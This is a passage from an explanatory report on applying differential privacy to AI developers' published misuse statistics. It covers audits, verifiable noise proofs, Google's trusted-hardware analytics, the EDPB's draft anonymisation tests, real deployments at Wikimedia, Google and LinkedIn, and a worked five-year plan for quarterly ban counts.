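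An audit wouldn't expose every kind of sabotage. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) warns that someone can plant a backdoor in privacy software that weakens the privacy guarantee as much as they like, while the output looks normal to everyone else. The auditor also has to confirm that the developer used the inspected program for the real release and ran it only once.

An auditor's public findings are another release of data about the same people. If the auditor announces that a published count of 204 was within 2 of the true count, readers learn that the true count was between 202 and 206, however much noise the developer had promised. Reporting only that the count matched the logs before the noise was added and that the program worked as described is safer. Users also lose some privacy to the auditor, who may read their conversations. The Imperial College lab that attacked Anthropic's summaries avoided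 this by working with finished data, but that meant it couldn't check the counts.

In September 2026, six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

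None of the commitments Stan lists mentions published statistics or sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor will therefore check a ban count or a value of ε only if the company asks.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they meet their duties under the Act, including transparency reporting. But the Act doesn't require them to add noise to their figures, so an auditor could confirm the counts without examining any privacy guarantee.

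### Proving that the noise is genuine

A developer can also prove that it calculated a noisy count correctly without showing anyone the records or the noise. Biswas and Cormode call this verifiable differential privacy. Their method uses commitments, which hide a value from everyone else and prevent the developer from changing it. Anyone can combine commitments to several values into a commitment to their sum, without seeing the values.

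1. Each person's value goes into an envelope, with a 1 for a flagged account and a 0 for any other.
2. The developer chooses a long series of secret bits, each 0 or 1, and seals them. It proves that every envelope holds a 0 or a 1 without revealing which.
3. The developer and an outside checker produce an equally long series of public coin flips. For each flip, both choose a random number and seal it, and only then do they open the envelopes. The sum of the two numbers decides the flip, so neither side can steer it.
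4. Wherever the public coin shows 1, the developer flips its secret bit.
5. The developer adds the resulting bits to the count and publishes the total. The checker combines all the envelopes, and the developer supplies the key to the combined one, which must hold exactly that total.

Here is the noise from four coins:

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
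| Public coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the true count is 202, the developer publishes 204. Readers then subtract 2, the average for four fair coins, which happens to give the exact count here. The public coins are fair, so the results are fair even if the developer's secret bits aren't. But only the developer knows the results, because they depend on the secret bits. The developer can't keep drawing until it likes the noise, because the checker takes part in every draw.

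Biswas and Cormode timed the method on one count covering a million people, with 262,144 coins. It took about 19 seconds on an Apple M1 computer, not counting the time to send messages. Proving and checking that each secret bit was a 0 or a 1 took 13 of those seconds.

The larger drawback is reduced accuracy. By the paper's formula, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 with δ at one in a million needs about 5,800 coins. At the same speed, that would take under a second, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 38, compared with 2.8 for ordinary Laplace noise. The number of coins also grows with 1/ε². Sun and He report that a single count takes over 30 minutes with ε = 0.001 and δ at one in ten billion.

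Sun and He replace the coins with a whole-number version of Laplace noise, built from binary digits. A number below 1,000 has at most ten binary digits, each set by an independent weighted coin flip, so the developer has far fewer secret bits to prove. Sun and He found that this made the proofs between 50 and about 4 million times faster to produce, with the largest gains at the smallest values of ε.

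These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone's computer to solve. Biswas and Cormode show that such an assumption is unavoidable. Without one, either a developer with unlimited computing power could cheat or a checker with unlimited computing power could break the privacy protection.

In one version of the method, people seal their own values in envelopes and publish the envelopes, so nobody can quietly drop or change them. Users can't do this for the misuse flags behind misuse statistics, because the developer's software decides which users to flag. The proof would therefore start from whatever flags the developer chose to seal.

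### How Google's system works

Google instead proves to outsiders which program processed the data. The proof comes from a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs a program in isolation, hidden even from the machine's operator. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google applies this to Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones, to learn what people use the app for without reading their transcripts.

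The details are in Google's technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). The system works in six steps:

1. If a user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some of their transcripts. It attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process the upload, the required ε and δ, and how many times the upload may be used.
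2. Before uploading, the phone checks that the encryption key comes from a key service running the expected code on trusted hardware. It also checks that the code and the policy appear in a public log, which stops Google from giving different phones different versions.
3. The key service gives decryption keys only to the programs named in the policy, and only if they run on trusted hardware.
4. On that hardware, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, reads one upload at a time and assigns it a topic, such as reminders or business meetings.
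5. Another program caps what each upload can add, counts the topics, adds noise and gives Google only the noisy counts.
6. The key service keeps a record of the privacy budget that each set of uploads has used. If Google restarted the service to erase this record, it would also destroy the keys to the data.

Anyone can compile the published code and check that the result matches the fingerprint in the log. Google's analysts can change the question they ask the model as often as they like, but even if they asked about one particular person, they would get only a noisy count.

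Google designed the system to withstand attacks by Google itself, including attacks that exploit the cap in the fifth step. The system bases this cap on the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Suppose an attacker mixes Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, of which 82 fall only into "normal" and 17 fall into both "normal" and "embarrassing". When the uploads are sorted by number of categories, the 83rd has one category if Alice's is only "normal" and two if hers is also "embarrassing", so an exact percentile would reveal her secret. To prevent this, the system adds noise when it estimates the percentile. It also uses a separate random set of uploads for the estimate, so that no upload is used for both the cap and the counts.

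#### What the guarantee covers

Google's published chart of topics has ε = 1. Lagzdin and Ramage call this a user-level guarantee, but Cheu and colleagues write that the current system protects a single upload. These descriptions agree only if each phone sends at most one upload per chart. For someone with ten uploads in the same chart, the limit on privacy loss would be ε = 10. Google plans to let its teams choose other units of protection, such as one user for one week.

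Users still have to trust several things that they can't check:

- The chip maker, which is AMD in Recorder's case, must be independent of Google and must not help it cheat.
- The hardware must not leak data through side channels, such as the length of encrypted files or the time that a program takes. Tandon (2026), in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, acknowledges "known attacks on current hardware".
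- Google must delete uploads on schedule. The key service erases expired keys, but outsiders can't verify that this happens on time.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design, which combines trusted hardware with a cryptographic method of adding up data so that privacy depends less on any single party.

Outsiders can verify much more about the Recorder system's privacy than about its accuracy. The policy doesn't fix the question the model is asked, because the privacy guarantee holds for any question. If a developer used such a system for misuse statistics and told the model to classify self-harm as "other", every check would still succeed. Fake uploads could also distort the counts, although the noise would still protect real users.

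According to Tandon, Google's system runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. That is as many messages as OpenAI sampled each month for the first version of Signals, so a chatbot developer could process a monthly sample this way if a small model classified messages well enough. But a chatbot's conversations are usually already on the developer's servers in readable form, so outsiders could use trusted hardware to check how the developer calculated a statistic, but not whether anyone had read the conversations.

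### What no calculation can check

Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware can only show what happened to records after a person or program labelled them. Suppose a developer had three serious incidents in a quarter, but an employee filed one as a billing complaint. The log would contain two serious incidents, and a proof would correctly confirm that the published figure is two plus correctly generated random noise. Nor would a proof reveal that the developer's classifier had missed half of all self-harm conversations.

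An auditor can test the labelling by planting test conversations that break a rule. If the classifier flags 60 out of 100, it catches about 60% of such conversations, give or take ten percentage points. The rate for real conversations may differ if users phrase things differently from the auditor. The auditor can also look for incidents in court filings, news reports and user complaints, and check whether each one appears in the log. This check will miss any incident that left no trace outside the company.

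NIST's final guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, by Near, Darais and colleagues, arrange the parts of a privacy guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top, the algorithms and software in the middle, and security and data collection at the bottom. A weakness at one level undermines everything above it, so an ε of 1 does little to protect users if any employee can copy the raw logs.

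### Europe's draft tests for anonymous data

In the EU, a claim that data are anonymous also has legal consequences, because the General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on such claims on 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a first version for public consultation, which closed in October, so the final text may differ. They contain three tests:

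- **No record isolation:** no unique combination of details in the data belongs to a single person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a person's record to other data about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous. If data fail any of them, the publisher has to investigate further, and the data may still be anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant. This has to hold for everyone in the data, so if one row of a misuse table exposes one person, the developer can't treat the whole table as anonymous.

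The linkage test mainly concerns individual records, so the inference test matters most for tables of totals. A conclusion is "specific" if it concerns one identifiable person. It is "meaningful" if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on their data, not just on facts about the wider population. One way to check this is to produce the output again without the person's record and see whether the conclusion still holds. Differential privacy rests on a similar idea. By this test, the study of red wine and cancer revealed nothing meaningful about John.

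#### Combining releases

The EDPB warns that readers can recover individual records by combining totals, especially totals from the same original data. In its example, a company publishes its engineers' total annual pay, which is €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and five of them are on a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

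In that example, the publisher can consider who has access to the internal report. A developer makes all its transparency reports public, so it has to assume that any reader can combine them.

Anthropic argues that planting conversations would be too difficult for what an attacker would gain. In its draft, the EDPB cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to judge and can change, but it allows a publisher to weigh the resources an attack would take against the value of what the attacker would learn. Anthropic could therefore still make its argument, but it would need evidence about the resources required.

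#### Checking again later

Identifying people tends to become easier as methods improve and more data become available, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make it easier still. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal data again, and data protection law applies to whatever the organisation does with them from then on. The EDPB therefore recommends reassessing the data periodically and allowing a safety margin from the start.

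For published statistics, the safety margin matters more than the later checks, because a developer can't recall tables that people have already saved.

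## A five-year plan for quarterly misuse statistics, worked through

A developer that plans to publish misuse statistics for years has to account for its later reports when choosing the noise for its first. Wikimedia, Google and LinkedIn have repeatedly published noisy statistics about many of the same people over months or years, and their choices are a useful starting point.

### Series that have run in practice

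| Series | What the guarantee protects | ε | Limit on contributions | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia page views by country | One device for one day | 1 | 10 pages a day | 18 views |
| Google mobility reports | One user for one day | 2.64 | 4 counts of visits a day at each of three geographic levels | 13 or 6 users |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | One member for one month, against one analyst | 34.9 | None; LinkedIn limits the results instead | 19 members |
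| LinkedIn hiring reports | One hire | 28.8 | One new job in three months (assumed) | 2.4 hires |

Google's δ is zero, and the other δ values are at most one in ten million. The ε values aren't directly comparable because each covers a different unit and period.

#### Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes how many views each Wikipedia page gets from each country every day. It doesn't track readers, so its servers can't limit how many views each reader adds to the counts. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reader's device does this instead, by marking the first ten different pages it opens each day. Wikimedia counts only the marked views. With ρ = 0.015 a day, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of √(10 / (2 × 0.015)) ≈ 18 views.

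Wikimedia leaves out noisy counts below 90. Over 95% of the published counts were within 50% of the true figure, and fewer than 0.1% of the counts above 150 were left out. *Preliminary results of Wikipedia readership research* (2026) uses the data to analyse what people in different regions read about.

The guarantee covers each day separately, so the privacy loss accumulates. For a device that opens ten pages a day for a year, ρ reaches 5.5 and ε about 24.

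Wikimedia had kept only hourly totals for earlier years, so it couldn't cap anyone's contribution to them. It protects 30 page views a day for 2017 to 2023 and 300 for 2015 to 2017. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 42 views for the later period and 424 for the earlier one. A developer would have the same problem if it deleted account identifiers from its enforcement logs before capping the counts.

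#### Google

During the pandemic, Google published how much visits to shops, parks, workplaces and other places had changed in each region, using data from users who had turned on Location History. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) reports an ε of 0.11 for each country or state count and 0.22 for each county count. A user can contribute to four visit counts at each level, which gives a daily ε of 4 × (0.11 + 0.11 + 0.22) = 1.76. Time at home and visits to workplaces add 0.44 each.

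Google withheld any percentage change that had at least a 5% chance of being off by more than ten percentage points because of the noise. It decided this from the noisy figures alone, so the decision used none of the privacy budget.

Google's *Community Mobility Reports* stopped receiving new data on 15 October 2022, according to their help page. The series covered about 1,000 days, so the daily ε values add up to about 2,700 for someone who was in every count. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives a tighter method, in which a release with a given ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2. This method lowers the total ε to about 310, with δ at one in a million, which still guarantees practically no privacy over the whole period.

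#### LinkedIn

LinkedIn's audience statistics let marketers ask which articles are popular with a group of members, such as chief executives in India. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam et al., 2020) describes a monthly privacy budget of about 3,000 units for each analyst. Each article listed with its count uses two units, so the budget covers at most about 1,500 listings. Once the budget is used up, the system blocks further queries until the next month. The privacy guarantee assumes that analysts don't pool their results.

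If an analyst asks the same question twice in a day, the system gives the same noisy answer, a technique LinkedIn had already used in *PriPeARL* (2018), its system for advertising reports. The noise changes the next day. If the true count stayed the same for 30 days, the average of the 30 answers would round to the exact count about 11% of the time.

LinkedIn's hiring reports list the top employers and jobs every month, based on the previous three months. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (Rogers, Rivera Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) calculates an ε of 4.8 for each month's employer tables and another 4.8 for its job tables, which add up to 9.6. But a hire in May counts in the reports for May, June and July, so Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* puts the total at 3 × 9.6 = 28.8.

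The hiring calculation also assumes that nobody starts two new jobs within three months. That is true of at least 95% of users in the data, but LinkedIn doesn't enforce it, so the others have weaker protection.

### Designing one report

In this hypothetical plan, a developer wants to publish, every quarter for five years, how many accounts it has banned, suspended or warned in each of 12 misuse categories. It wants one privacy guarantee to cover everything these tables reveal about an account.

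An account counts once in a category, however many of its messages broke the rules, and in at most two categories a quarter. If it belongs in more, the developer counts it in the two most serious, using a ranking fixed before the series began. Choosing two at random would protect users equally well but would leave some of the worst cases out of the count.

Over 20 quarters, an account can therefore add 1 to as many as 40 figures. With Gaussian noise, the sensitivity for the whole series is √40, or about 6.3. The developer sets the total ρ at 0.1. By the formula from Bun and Steinke, the standard deviation of the noise is

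√(40 / (2 × 0.1)) = 14.1 accounts

With δ at one in a billion, ρ = 0.1 converts to

ε = 0.1 + 2√(0.1 × 20.7) = 3.0

Lowering δ to one in a trillion would raise ε only to 3.4, with no change in the noise.

An ε of 3 means that a reader who starts out 50% sure of a suspicion could end up about 95% sure. In practice, Gaussian noise protects users much better than that limit suggests. Suppose an attacker knows every other account's record, has all 240 published figures, and must guess whether an account appeared in two particular categories every quarter. The guess will be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

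Few accounts would ever be in that position. An account that the developer bans once, in one category, has a total ε of about 0.46.

### How much the noise matters

| True count | Noise as a share of the count | Range of published figures, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 999,972 to 1,000,028 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 972 to 1,028 |
| 50 | 28% | 22 to 78 |

The noise has no practical effect on the first category and matters only for small changes in the second. The difference between two quarters includes noise from both, with a combined standard deviation of 20, so readers should ignore any change smaller than about 39 accounts. For example, a rise from 1,000 to 1,020 could be noise, but a rise to 1,100 would be clear.

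The category with 50 cases would have to rise to nearly 90 before readers could be confident it had grown. Adding up four quarters helps, since a yearly total of 200 has noise of 28, or 14%. For categories with a handful of cases, the developer would need the other approaches described for rare incidents.

#### A lower limit on repeat appearances

Most of the noise protects accounts that appear in all 20 quarters. A banned account can't appear in all of them unless the developer keeps reinstating it. If the developer counts each account in at most four quarters, the sensitivity falls to √8 and the noise to 6.3. The error for the category with a count of 50 then falls from 28% to 13%.

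The developer would have to keep a record for five years of how many times it had counted each account. Users it warns quarter after quarter would also drop out of the figures once they reached the limit. This trade-off is reasonable if the report mainly covers bans, but bad if it is meant to show whether warnings work.

### Adding ten regions

Suppose the developer now splits every category into ten regions. This raises the number of published figures from 240 to 2,400. The noise in each figure stays at 14.1 because the developer assigns each account to one region a quarter, so an account can still affect only two figures in each report. If someone travels or uses software that hides their location, the developer has to choose one region for them. Counting every account in two regions would raise the noise to 20.

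The trouble is that the counts shrink while the noise doesn't.

| Worldwide count | Average region | Noise as a share | Region with 1% of cases | Noise as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14% | 10 | 141% |
| 50 | 5 | 283% | 0 or 1 | Over 1,000% |

The regional figures for the largest category are excellent. For the category with 1,000 cases, a reader could tell an average region from one with twice as many cases, but not from one with 20% more. For the category with 50 cases, the regional figures are useless, because if a region's true count is 5, the developer will publish a negative number 36% of the time.

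Readers will probably want worldwide totals too. They can add up the ten regional figures, but the sum has noise of 45. The developer could publish a separate worldwide table, though each account would then affect up to four figures a quarter. It could also publish the worldwide table every quarter and the regional one only once a year.

| Tables published | Noise, worldwide | Noise, one region | Average regional count for a category of 1,000 a quarter |
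|---|---|---|---|
| Regional every quarter | 45 | 14 | 100 |
| Both every quarter | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Worldwide every quarter, regional every year | 16 | 16 | Up to 400 |

All three options keep the total ρ at 0.1. The last option counts each account in at most two categories and one region in the yearly table. Each account can then affect 50 figures instead of 40, so the noise rises from 14.1 to 15.8. The regional error for a category of 1,000 falls to about 4% if few accounts recur within the year.

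The yearly regional table seems clearly the best of these. Quarterly regional figures would be justified only if the developer expected misuse to move quickly between regions and readers needed to see those shifts.

### Rules for releasing the tables

The noise calculation holds only if the developer follows the same rules for all 20 reports.

**The developer should fix the tables in advance.** It should choose the categories, regions and caps before it looks at the data, and publish every cell, including those where the true count is zero. This prevents a new row from revealing that somebody did something new. It also stops readers from comparing old and new category boundaries to isolate the people who fall between them. Google followed this rule by adding noise to a fixed set of counts, including the zeros.

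It is hard to choose caps and cut-offs without looking at the data. Wikimedia chose its own after testing them on real page views, and Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover that testing. A developer could test on data from an older period that it will never publish, or on invented data.

The developer should add noise to each figure only once. If a figure from March appears again in the annual report, the developer should copy it exactly, so that readers can't average away the noise. If every report instead repeated all the earlier quarters with new noise, after 20 reports the developer would have published 210 quarterly tables instead of 20, and ε would be 10.4 instead of 3.0.

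**The developer should draw the noise only once for each count.** The noise will sometimes make a published count negative, or make it rise in a quarter when the true count fell. Rerunning the program until the figure looks sensible would bias the series and weaken the privacy guarantee. The developer can note that a category is too small to measure, as long as it bases the note on the noisy figure. The downloadable file should keep negative numbers, because replacing them with zero would make yearly totals too high.

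The developer should also keep the noise values secret or delete them, since anyone who had them could recover the exact counts.

The developer should reserve part of the budget for revisions. If it discovers that it filed a batch of fraud bans under malware, the corrected table will need new noise, which uses more of the budget. Setting aside a tenth of the total ρ raises the noise in the ordinary tables from 14.1 to 14.9 and covers corrections to two of the 20 quarters. Without a reserve, the developer would have to leave a known mistake in place or exceed the limit it had promised.

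The developer can also use the reserve when it changes its classifier. When Google changed how it calculated visits, it recalculated a total for a past period, typically with about 10% of the usual budget, and compared this with the sum of the noisy figures it already had. It used the ratio between them to adjust later figures and didn't reissue its old tables.

The developer could use the whole reserve to apply its new classifier to one old quarter. The new counts would have noise of 10. For a category of 1,000, the ratio of new to old counts would typically be off by about 1.8 percentage points, which is accurate enough to show whether a 20% jump came from the new classifier.

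This won't fix every break in a series. Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* warns that figures for regions published before May 2020 may contain a lasting shift that began in mid-April. A developer should mark the dates of such shifts in the data file too.

One person or team should keep a list of everything the developer publishes about these accounts and how much budget each release uses, so that two teams don't use the same budget. For example, suppose researchers want an extra table in which each account appears in one cell. With noise of 10, the table uses a ρ of 0.005, or half the reserve. If the reserve is gone, they can't publish the table.

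Wikimedia shows why the list has to include older products. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikimedia still publishes an earlier dataset of page views by country, which rounds counts up to the next hundred and leaves out pages with 1,000 views or fewer. An attacker could have bots view an obscure page exactly 1,000 times from every country, then email someone a link to it. If that person opens the link, the page appears in the data for their country. One extra view would be almost impossible to detect in the newer, noisy dataset, but the attack still works while the rounded one is available.

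Next to each table, the developer should publish ε, δ, the noise distribution, the unit of privacy, the contribution limits and the period the guarantee covers. Readers can then avoid mistaking noise for a trend, and the developer can't blame an error on more noise than it disclosed.

Triedman and colleagues gave 15 people with experience in data science the documentation for both Wikimedia datasets. Fourteen could state the range of likely true values for a single figure. But only three knew that averaging ten days of noisy counts makes the result more precise, and several thought it would make it less precise. A developer should therefore calculate and publish the margins for the figures and comparisons readers are most likely to use. In the basic plan, these are ±28 for one quarter, ±39 for a change between quarters and ±55 for a yearly total.

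The developer could also list its parameters in a public register, which would make them easier to compare with other organisations'. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes this information as scattered across papers, blog posts and talks, with no standard format. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced such a register. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed that NIST host it, and Howarth's later timeline set the launch for about August 2026.

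### Assumptions that would break the guarantee

The plan assumes one account per person. If one person has five accounts and the developer acts against all five in two categories every quarter, ρ rises from 0.1 to 2.5 and ε rises from 3 to about 17.

The program also has to enforce the caps. If a bug let an account count in all 12 categories every quarter, its ε would rise to 7.7. The published tables would look normal, so the developer should test the program with invented accounts that break every rule at once.

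Some enforcement decisions depend on other accounts. Suppose investigators look into one fraudulent account and find 40 more through it. The noise is enough to hide any one of the 41 records, but not a jump of 41. Someone who knows about the investigation could learn that it led to many bans. To hide that, the developer would have to protect the whole network as one unit, which would take far more noise.

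The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the developer publishes no exact figures about the same accounts, because the Digital Services Act may require a developer with EU users to publish them. The developer can still promise that the quarterly tables add little to what the report required by the Act reveals, but it shouldn't tell EU users that ε = 3 covers everything it publishes about them.

Finally, the plan assumes that the series stops after 20 quarters. If the developer continues for another five years with the same noise, ε for an account that appears in every report rises to 4.3. To keep ε at 3 for ten years, the developer would have to use noise of 20 from the first report.
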